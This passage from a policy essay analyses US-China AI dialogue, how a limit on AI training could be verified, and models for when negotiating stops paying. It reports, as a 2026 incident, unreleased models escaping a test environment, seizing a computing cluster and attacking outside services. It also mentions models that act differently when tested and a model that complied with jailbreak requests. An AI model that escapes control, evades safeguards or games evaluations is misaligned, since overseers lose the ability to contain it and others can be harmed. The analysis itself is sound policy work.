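The best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If American officials believe this, a tie should look better to them, but China should find a freeze less attractive because it could hope to overtake. Bessent, however, thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind.

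### Would a government that fears AI still cheat?

Verification would still matter if the fear that led a government to sign also kept it from building a superintelligence in secret, because the government could cheat by building a less capable model. A secret model that found software flaws better than any legal one would be useful to an intelligence agency, and nobody would expect it to end the world. A government might also cheat to protect itself because it suspected its rival of cheating.

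A government could also believe that AI is dangerous in other people's hands. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, not the AI agents, and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Companies should answer for what their models do, but an official who attributes loss of control to bad management may conclude that a well-managed secret project would be safe.

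For example, under the same invented values, a government that estimates a 20% risk of disaster in an open race should sign. But if it estimates a 5% risk from its own careful project, and thinks the project would win if nobody found out, cheating is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, which is better than a tie.

Fear makes the inspectors' job easier, because a government caught cheating would restart the race it wanted to avoid. If a government had an 80% chance of winning that race and put the race's risk at 20%, even a 23% chance of being caught would deter it from cheating. If it put the risk at 8%, it would still sign, but inspectors would need a 64% chance of catching it. Frightened leaders could therefore accept weaker verification, but they would still need some. They would also worry that their successors might not share their fear.

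### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began before Trump's second term. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda because models from either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere, though it accepted that scepticism about such talks was appropriate.

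Bessent said in Beijing that the two governments would discuss guardrails, and described China as "substantially behind us", according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). He mainly wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes his plan for a protocol on "best practices" to keep "nonstate actors" from getting the models. This goal suits both governments and requires neither to limit itself.

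*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also saw the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives China a reason to tell the Americans as little as possible.

On 20 September Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

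The two governments used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz points out a more serious gap, that nobody had explained which incidents the channel was for. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

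The next round was due in November, and Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gave no separate date for the round and no details of who would staff the channel. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack if the two sides lack shared criteria for what to report and how to respond.

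Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

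It isn't clear whether the dialogue held its November round as a separate meeting. Neither the Chinese account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards, as AsiaOne reports them, mentions such a meeting or describes a working incident channel. Bessent announced the summit's only concrete result on AI the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

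The military agreement extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but nobody can check whether the governments comply. An outsider can't tell whether an officer thought about an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it, and the governments haven't said which military actions count as major. The agreement is easy to sign because it requires the governments to give up something they probably don't want. The Biological Weapons Convention was easy for the United States to sign in 1972 for the same reason.

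Three days before the summit, however, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said these restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will probably take up much of their time.

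Chips and minerals may also give negotiators something to trade. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that by May the United States had eased controls on some AI chips, such as the H200, while China had suspended its export controls on rare earths until November. An American government could in principle offer chips in exchange for inspections. China might not be very interested, since Bessent says it has ordered few H200s while it builds up its own chip industry.

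### How worried each government is

Chinese officials talk more about losing control of AI than American officials do. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

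Warnings from the country that is behind are weak evidence that it is afraid, because it would want to slow the leader down even if it weren't. The *Qiushi* essay is somewhat better evidence than Xi's speeches at summits, since the journal's main readers are party officials rather than American negotiators. American officials would have more reason to believe the warnings if Beijing accepted restraints that put China at a disadvantage, such as making DeepSeek delay a model or letting foreign experts test an inspection device in a Chinese data centre.

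Trump's position is easier to interpret. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. By the calculation above, a leading country should not sign a limit if its president sees almost no risk of disaster, and Trump hasn't offered to. A bad accident could quickly change his view, and he has already accepted talks about incidents. But negotiators can't rely on an accident happening, and one bad enough to change his mind might show that AI had already become very hard to control.

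People who follow the talks mostly hope for modest results. At a Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily. He thinks the two governments see the risks too differently and lack the data they would need. Sheehan suggested that the governments work on technical problems, such as how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public.

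Even that could help with verification later. Engineers who have compared tests for dangerous behaviour would find it easier to agree on what a treaty should prohibit. Chan also thinks Xi's approval of the talks matters, because Chinese officials need a signal from top leaders before they can engage.

### What AI companies and their employees want

American AI companies face the same problem as the two governments, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not demand an immediate slowdown.

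The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined the letter's reasoning and found some evidence that companies are close to automating AI research. It thought there were more qualitative arguments behind the claims that such automation would be dangerous and that pacing was a good response. But it couldn't rule out these claims, and it supported preparing for the possibility.

IFP also found the word "pacing" vague. Its version would set thresholds based on which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into serving customers or making AI safer. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

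Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants American law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the frontier companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

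David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would be using regulation to protect itself from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford evaluators more easily than a new one can. But the waiting period would apply to whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Sacks's criticism also shows that even a domestic rule that leading companies support faces opposition close to the president.

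These proposals would be harder to turn into an international agreement than a limit on training would be. To check that a Chinese company had waited 60 days, American inspectors would need to know what its employees were asking a finished model to do, which is one of the hardest things to monitor. IFP's version has the same difficulty.

A domestic law could still help. American companies would get used to having outsiders in their offices, and evaluators would learn what evidence they need. China would not trust those evaluators' conclusions, but its negotiators could ask for the access that American companies already give evaluators.

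### The distance to a verified limit

By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk, but had not agreed on anything that an inspector could check.

| What a verified limit needs | What governments had announced |
|---|---|
| A regular forum | A dialogue, with unclear results from its November round |
| A way to report accidents | An agreed channel, with no published threshold or staffing |
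| A limit that both accept | None; Trump opposes global rules |
| Declared chips and data centres | No exchange of lists |
| Inspection tools that both trust | No joint tests |
| Access for inspectors | No offer from either side |

Cold War precedents suggest that the remaining steps could take either weeks or years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks later, but they did not sign SALT I until 1972. Before the test ban, they had been negotiating over tests for years, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests without inspectors. A limit on AI training would need more cooperation than either treaty, so the short gap between the hotline and the test ban is probably a poor guide.

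American law adds another obstacle. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can avoid that vote by making a political agreement, but a successor can cancel it just as easily, as Trump did in 2018 when he withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Chinese negotiators will remember that when they decide how many secrets to reveal in exchange for American restraint.

IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare verification measures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI systems, would lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, share test hardware with others and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would improve their ability to monitor foreign computing without anyone's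 permission.

The expense of these steps is small compared with the harm of a failed negotiation. IFP wants the Center to have a budget of at least $84 million a year, which is about what four idle days would cost at Colossus 2. The steps also don't require Trump to accept a limit. A government that expects to win the race could still want to know what Chinese data centres are doing, and if it later became frightened, it would already have done some of the preparation.

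The same report recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to give the United States more time and leverage. Tighter controls would leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find, but they might also encourage smuggling and persuade Chinese officials that verification is another way to keep China behind. An American government that pursued both the controls and a verified agreement would need to explain which restrictions it would lift if China accepted inspections.

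### States outside the agreement

The United States and China could not verify a limit by themselves, even if both wanted to. They would need cooperation from Taiwan, home of TSMC; the Netherlands, home of ASML; and South Korea, home of the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung.

Taiwan is the most awkward case. Inspectors would have to work inside TSMC's factories, but China considers Taiwan part of its territory and would object to any treaty that treated it as a state. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem after China took over Taiwan's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the IAEA kept inspecting Taiwanese reactors under an arrangement that involved the United States. A similar arrangement might work for chip factories, though they are far more valuable to China than the reactors were.

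Other countries also own or host many chips. Epoch AI attributes 82% of recently installed AI computing power to the United States and China together. If other countries had the remaining 18% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, they had about 3.6 million. That is at least seven times what the MIRI researcher thinks could escape monitoring worldwide. If a fifth of those chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 1.2 million would remain after five years, slightly more than Colossus 2 has today. No single one of these countries has close to that many, but an agreement between the United States and China would need to include those with the most chips quickly.

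Small countries have several reasons to stay out of an agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies, and that few have large intelligence services. Their AI companies could also undercut competitors that have to follow the rules, and would lobby to keep that advantage. If one of these companies built a superintelligence, it would profit from a danger shared by everyone.

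A member of the agreement could cheat by paying for a laboratory in a country outside it. Researchers could also move to such a country on their own initiative. MIRI worries that even a handful could greatly strengthen a weak programme. They would bring their knowledge but lose access to their former employers' data centres, so a shortage of chips would hold them back for some years.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or publish banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to work on safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outside government to hire. The payments seem more practical than the prohibitions. Paying 500 researchers $2 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, whereas a ban on publishing ideas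 would face a constitutional challenge in American courts and be hard to enforce elsewhere.

MIRI proposes giving countries that join access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would get no new chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can put pressure on states that pursue dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. AI chips are a better target for sanctions than uranium, since a country can mine uranium at home but can't make a modern AI chip without foreign suppliers.

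Starting with a deal between the United States and China still seems right. They have most of the computing power and nearly all the leading models, and they could pay for the early monitoring that smaller countries can't afford. Negotiations among dozens of governments would take longer, and Trump has accepted talks with China while rejecting global rules. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would need to be involved from the start so that inspectors could enter their factories without delay.

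Other countries have accepted an agreement drafted by two powers before, though they might resent another. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments then negotiated changes, including a stronger promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nearly every country eventually joined. But France and China did not join until 1992, 24 years later, and India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons and never joined. Important countries would have to join an AI agreement much faster if the computing power needed to build a dangerous system kept falling.

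## When negotiating stops being worthwhile

Important countries might join an agreement too late, and the United States and China might never reach one. A government therefore has to decide how long to keep negotiating, knowing that a rival may cheat even if the talks succeed.

### When the expected gain no longer covers the cost

Talks are worth continuing while:

p × [(1 − c) × D + c × C − N] > K

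Here *p* is the chance that talks produce a deal, and *c* is the chance that a covert project overtakes it. *D* is the value of a deal that holds, *C* the value of a deal on which somebody cheats successfully, and *N* the value of having no deal. *K* is the cost of the talks. All the values are on a scale from 0 to 1, which can stand for the chance of a good long-term future. Solving for *c* gives the highest risk of cheating at which talks still pay:

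c < (D − N − K/p) ÷ (D − C)

A pessimist expects an AI race to end badly. One Plan A author, for example, gives a 95% chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown and 20% with no slowdown, so *D* is 0.95 and *N* is 0.2. If *C* is 0.1, *p* is 0.1 and *K* is 0.01, talks are worthwhile until *c* reaches about 76%. An optimist might think a race has a 50% chance of going well and a deal would raise that only to 60%. With *C* and *p* unchanged and *K* at 0.005, talks stop being worthwhile when *c* reaches 10%.

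| Values | Talks pay while c is below |
|---|---|
| Pessimist | 76% |
| Pessimist, but only a 3% chance of a deal | 49% |
| Pessimist, but a badly run slowdown (D = 0.5) | 50% |
| Pessimist, but a less dangerous race (N = 0.5) | 41% |
| Optimist | 10% |

The disagreement is mostly about how bad no deal would be. Changing only *N* to the optimist's value reduces the pessimist's limit from 76% to 41%, while changing only *D* reduces it to 60%. The limit also depends on the chance of a deal. Friedman notes that *AI 2040*'s authors individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. Over that range, the pessimist's limit rises from 49% to 80%.

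A cost of 0.01 is large, because it means that negotiating lowers the chance of a good future by one percentage point. Paying diplomats couldn't lower it that much, but it might fall that far if ministers put off other safety measures while they waited for a deal. If negotiating didn't lower the chance at all, the pessimist's limit would be 88% and the optimist's 20%. So if *c* were 80%, the pessimist should sign a deal that somebody else had negotiated, but shouldn't put much effort into seeking one.

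These values will also change. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If domestic laws made a race safer, *N* would rise and a risky international deal would be less attractive. Meanwhile, *c* probably rises each year as a covert project needs less computing power. Talks stop being worthwhile when *c* passes the limit, so two governments with identical intelligence about hidden chips could sensibly choose to stop negotiating many years apart.

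### Breakdown is a bigger risk than cheating

The rule above leaves out deals that end openly. The Plan A author who supplied the pessimist's values estimates a risk of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or forces the parties to act. A colleague estimates a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously decays within ten years. The author thinks a breakdown would be slightly better than successful cheating, by a factor of about 1.3.

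Suppose these outcomes don't overlap, so that the deal holds in the remaining 30% of cases. With the pessimist's values, a deal is worth:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37

That is still well above 0.2, the value of no deal, so a 10% chance of a deal justifies losing up to 0.017 in value by negotiating. For the optimist, the same risks reduce the value of a deal to about 0.27, far below the 0.5 he expects without one. He should refuse to sign even if he loses nothing by negotiating.

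The pessimist loses about 0.41 to breakdown and about 0.17 to cheating, so halving the risk of breakdown would help more than twice as much as halving the risk of cheating. The breakdown figure is probably too high, because the 50% chance of breakdown includes deals that only weaken. The two risks are also linked, since a deal is easier to cheat on when its inspections are neglected.

The colleague puts the risk of breakdown or decay at 35–40% for the first five years. If the ten-year risk is 50%, a deal that survives the first five years has only about a 20% chance of failing in the next five. A higher risk in the early years is plausible, because new inspectors make more mistakes and a new president may want to cancel a predecessor's agreement.

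Inspectors can't prevent most breakdowns of an agreement. Friedman points out that monitoring can show whether a state has kept an obligation, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Under *Article XV* of MIRI's draft treaty (on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website), a state that left would remain exposed to "protective actions", which could include force, if there were credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence. This should deter a small country from leaving, but is a much weaker threat to a nuclear power.

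One of Plan A's authors would prepare for the deal's collapse by having each country keep an agreed stock of chips in storage. If the deal ended, the countries would destroy the vulnerable data centres they had built abroad and go back to the stored chips, leaving each with roughly the share of chips it held before the deal. Friedman thinks that because these data centres are vulnerable, a government could be tempted to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan adds that if China's economy came to depend less on chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction on purpose.

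### Why promises weaken as one side pulls ahead

The political scientist James Fearon described the underlying difficulty in 1995, and Robert Powell later developed the analysis. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Both states can therefore act rationally and still end up in a war that leaves them worse off than a bargain would. Powell showed that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power, because states can adjust their bargains to slow ones.

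A small model shows how this could end an AI deal. Suppose the deal gives the leading state a share *s* of the benefits. If the deal ends, the leader has a chance *q* of taking everything, and each state loses *d*. The leader stays as long as *q* − *d* is no more than *s*, and the follower stays as long as (1 − *q*) − *d* is no more than 1 − *s*. So the deal survives while *q* is within *d* of *s*. For example, if the leader's share is 60% and each state's loss from a breakdown equals 15% of the total benefits, the deal survives while the leader's chance of winning is between 45% and 75%.

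The states could renegotiate as *q* changed. But a follower that expected *q* to reach 95% would expect to end up with very little, so it would have a reason to break the deal while its chances were still good. An agreement that holds both states to the same level of AI reduces this problem by keeping *q* roughly constant. It works less well if a covert project, or progress in chipmaking, lets one of them pull ahead.

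Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue for early deals. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets one unit. If each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would prefer 5,000 each. Both would still accept an even split if the United States' chance of winning were anywhere from about 8% to 92%. At 99%, the United States would want at least 9,100 units, leaving little to bargain over.

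This is more hopeful than the earlier calculation, in which a country with an 80% chance of winning accepted a tie only if it feared disaster. That calculation assumed that a country would value a win as much as it would dislike a loss, whereas Forethought assumes it would dislike a loss much more. Chinese and American leaders may well feel that way about being dominated by the other country, though nobody has tested whether their attitudes to risk follow such a simple curve.

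Even an attractive deal needs some way to keep countries from abandoning it. Forethought suggests letting both countries grow in step, so that neither can win by cheating once, and keeping each able to disable the other's AI. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept each side vulnerable by limiting defences against nuclear missiles. Countries could also limit a deal to 20 years and then renegotiate it, much as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years. But countries might then race for a strong position just before the talks.

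The United States might also try to show that it wouldn't exploit a decisive lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds this hard if rivals are confident that America would win and would want to dominate them, but more promising if they are unsure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that both countries would be better off cooperating than racing to superintelligence, but that no realistic commitment can change a state's incentives when the state thinks its survival is at stake. So reassurance also works best early, before anyone is sure who will win.

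### Sign early, or wait for better rules

MIRI wants states to sign an agreement before AI does the research, and it expects frightened leaders to do whatever verification requires, which a MIRI researcher calls "verification at gunpoint". If ordinary inspections weren't enough, these leaders would spend billions of dollars on better ones or demand more intrusive access, and they would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of a country that refused.

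This is a good reply to people who think states would never accept inspections, but it assumes that leaders are already convinced. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will to sign their treaty. They also ask what governments should do if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, as many experts believe. Talks could still make sense if their downsides were small. With *D* = 0.98, *N* = 0.9, *C* = 0.8, *p* = 0.1 and *K* = 0.001, they are worthwhile until *c* reaches 39%. A government with those beliefs should negotiate, but it would be unlikely to threaten war over an inspection.

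Some people who want a deal worry about signing too early. One of Plan A's authors argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than what researchers achieve during it. A long pause before the invention of the transformer would have produced safety research on systems that developers then abandoned. Researchers may learn more from AI close to the dangerous level, and could use that AI to help with their research. A deal could also let developers accept a "safety tax". For example, they could all agree not to build models that reason in a form people can't read, and use more computing power to make up for the lost performance.

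By this account, a bad slowdown could be worse than none, because it could use up political support and a country's lead while leaving more computing power for a later race. But the author thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing. He or she estimates that a crude one, enforced by harsh limits on computing power, has a 50% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 20% for no slowdown. With those estimates, talks are worthwhile under the rule until *c* reaches 50%.

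Critics reply that the more sophisticated slowdown would be easier to get wrong, because regulators would have to decide repeatedly whether a more powerful model was safe, and nobody has written rules for reliably telling good safety arguments from bad ones. A halt needs fewer such decisions at first. The choice depends partly on how long the deal will last. If it collapses after three years, Plan A will have produced more research than a halt would have, with the help of better AI, but developers will also be closer to building something they can't control.

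This argument supports careful drafting more than delay. A government can sign a simple agreement to pause before AI does the research, then negotiate the harder rules during the pause. If it waits for perfect rules, it loses years in which inspectors could have been counting chips.

### Build a lead first

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States should first get further ahead of China. It estimates that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic supports safety talks with China but thinks they are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage. It argues that in a close race, companies would skip safety tests and governments would be reluctant to regulate.

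One clear advantage of a lead over a treaty is that the United States could use it without inspecting anyone. With an 18-month lead, American companies could pause for a year to work on safety and still be ahead. Some evidence also suggests that Chinese companies are less careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

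But a lead that makes the United States feel secure could make a deal impossible. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to push China towards a limit that binds both countries. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why Americans should assume they would still control an AI powerful enough to give them that advantage.

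Friedman argues that Washington will object to any deal that lets China catch up, while Beijing will see any deal that preserves a decisive American lead as containment. Perfect inspections wouldn't help if no division of the benefits were acceptable to both governments. The critic of Plan A also doubts that China expects to fall behind, since it leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. One of Plan A's authors replies that if China caught up in AI, the United States would become more interested in a deal.

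Timing is the main weakness of Anthropic's plan. The plan would secure the lead by 2028, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. In September, after unusually rapid progress since the summer, Anthropic's own chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI (Amodei, 2026). Bauschard notes that Amodei still regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger. The two aims are compatible only if American companies can slow down without losing the lead, or if China slows down too.

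### Wait for a crisis

Governments often act only after something has gone wrong. Chatham House (2026) argues that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone, citing the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and the 2007–08 financial crisis. An AI crisis could similarly create a brief opening for cooperation that had seemed impossible.

Chernobyl is a limited precedent for reaching an agreement after a crisis. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and providing assistance after them, but they didn't agree to stop building reactors. A crisis may produce a channel for reporting incidents much more easily than a limit on development.

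It is also unclear whether a near miss in 2026 helped bring about AI talks between the United States and China. In a September commentary on Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were gathering to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN published the story on 18 September, and the two countries announced their AI dialogue eight days later. Wang suggests a connection, but neither government has confirmed one, and American officials had been discussing such talks since May.

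The same rule can be used to compare negotiating now with waiting for a crisis. Suppose a deal has a 5% chance now, with *c* at 20%, and a 40% chance after a crisis, by which time *c* has risen to 50%. With the pessimist's other values, and ignoring the cost of talks, trying now is worth 0.029 and trying after a crisis is worth 0.13. Waiting is better only if the chance of a suitable crisis is above 22%. A suitable crisis would have to frighten leaders enough to change their minds but leave them able to respond.

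Governments can also negotiate now and try again after a crisis, so waiting makes sense only if an early failure would spoil the later attempt. They would need to test their inspection equipment before the crisis, because an opening for a deal might last months and the equipment could take a year or two to develop. Such preparation, which IFP calls "option value", is useful even to a government that hasn't decided whether it wants a limit.

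### Rely on deterrence and sabotage

States might restrain each other without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, describes a situation in which any country that tries to build a dominant AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The threat alone could keep progress slow, without the rivals having to trust each other or agree on who gets what.

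The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would tempt a state to launch a nuclear first strike. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *L* is the loss from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the strike, the prize must be worth at least:

[I + (1 − π) × L] ÷ π

With invented values of *I* = 1 and *L* = 100, a strike with a 10% chance of disarming the enemy needs a prize worth 910, while a strike with a 90% chance needs a prize worth only about 12. Nuclear deterrence works because retaliation is almost certain. The paper argues that a state that loses the race to AI as capable as humans would have no way to retaliate, and that if the winner lost control of its AI, the loser would be ruined as well.

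This assumes that powerful AI would immediately make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless, which is far from certain. Nuclear weapons may also discourage sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage, but suggests that China and the United States would be unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless. Leaders may also dismiss the danger as science fiction. That makes war less likely, but also makes the threat of sabotage less believable.

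Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under an agreed halt. They work for MIRI and favour a halt, but one of their objections to mutual sabotage doesn't depend on that preference. Mutual sabotage would require each country's security to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing its AI, but poor enough for a rival government to see what it was doing and interfere.

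Deterrence therefore also works only for a limited time. A government can't sabotage a project it can't find, and a covert project that needs only a few thousand chips would be as hard to sabotage as to inspect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence will be temporary because chips and algorithms will improve, though it could allow more time for safety research. Deterrence makes more sense as a way to enforce an agreement, or to gain time to reach one, than as a fallback after verification has failed.

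### Objections to the deal itself

Some critics would oppose a deal even if it worked. Plan A would connect monitoring equipment to nearly all the world's AI computing. If people come to use AI for their work, political campaigns and private problems, governments could use that equipment to read almost everything that matters. The plan includes services that keep no record of conversations, but one critic points out that it fully guarantees this for only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It allows weaker guarantees for up to 100 million and none for most of the rest. A government could also drop the privacy rules and keep the equipment.

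One of the plan's authors replies that surveillance would be worse without the deal, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He says the plan would still work reasonably well if far more of the computing were private. Negotiators could adopt this useful concession early by choosing equipment that reports only whether a violation has occurred. But a government could still change the equipment in its own country, and its rival would have little reason to object, because it would care about hidden training runs and not about foreign citizens' privacy.

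The same critic thinks the deal lacks a way to settle disputes. In the *AI 2040* story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works, and American regulators consider it dangerous. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are meant to keep disputes from being decided simply by which country is more powerful. Governments can detect incoming missiles with radar, but only a panel of experts could judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and they might disagree.

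The author replies that even such a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure. He may be right, but a government would want to know how disputes would be resolved before letting a rival threaten its data centres. The lack of a procedure lowers *p* now and raises the risk of breakdown later.

If someone gives these harms enough weight, the decision rule can favour ending talks at once. If surveillance reduced the pessimist's *D* from 0.95 to 0.3, talks wouldn't be worthwhile even if nobody ever cheated. But this argument applies only to deals that require such surveillance. A halt that switched chips off and metered their power wouldn't expose anyone's conversations, although MIRI's version would also restrict what researchers could publish and teach.

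### What an agreement is worth if nobody can check it

Time is running out only if an agreement nobody can verify isn't worth signing. States have signed many such agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40% of the weapons they regulated. This shows that governments accept such agreements, but not that the agreements work. Governments may sign them mainly when they give up little by doing so, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

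The value of an unverified agreement depends on how much an honest state loses when another one cheats. If a rival secretly violates a halt, the honest state could lose everything. If a rival fails to report an accident through an incident channel, the honest state is roughly where it would have been without the channel. Suppose the channel raises the chance of a good future from 0.2 to 0.21 if the other side reports its accidents, and leaves it at 0.2 if the other side stays silent. Suppose also that governments have a 90% chance of agreeing on the details, and that holding the talks lowers the chance of a good future by 0.001. The talks are then worthwhile unless the chance that the other side stays silent is above about 89%.

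A channel could still do harm if officials took silence as proof that nothing had happened. Wang reports that the two countries haven't agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, or whether one of them can set the threshold alone. They need to settle this, but they can test their answers on minor accidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

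Friedman would build up from measures like these, suggesting shared tests for particular catastrophic capabilities, visits to declared civilian data centres, and export-control relief that depends on China's cooperation. Each side could reverse its concessions. This approach keeps *C* close to *N* and could reduce the risk of breakdown by giving officials practice at resolving small disputes. It wouldn't stop a race, and it might move too slowly to reach a limit before a covert project becomes easy.

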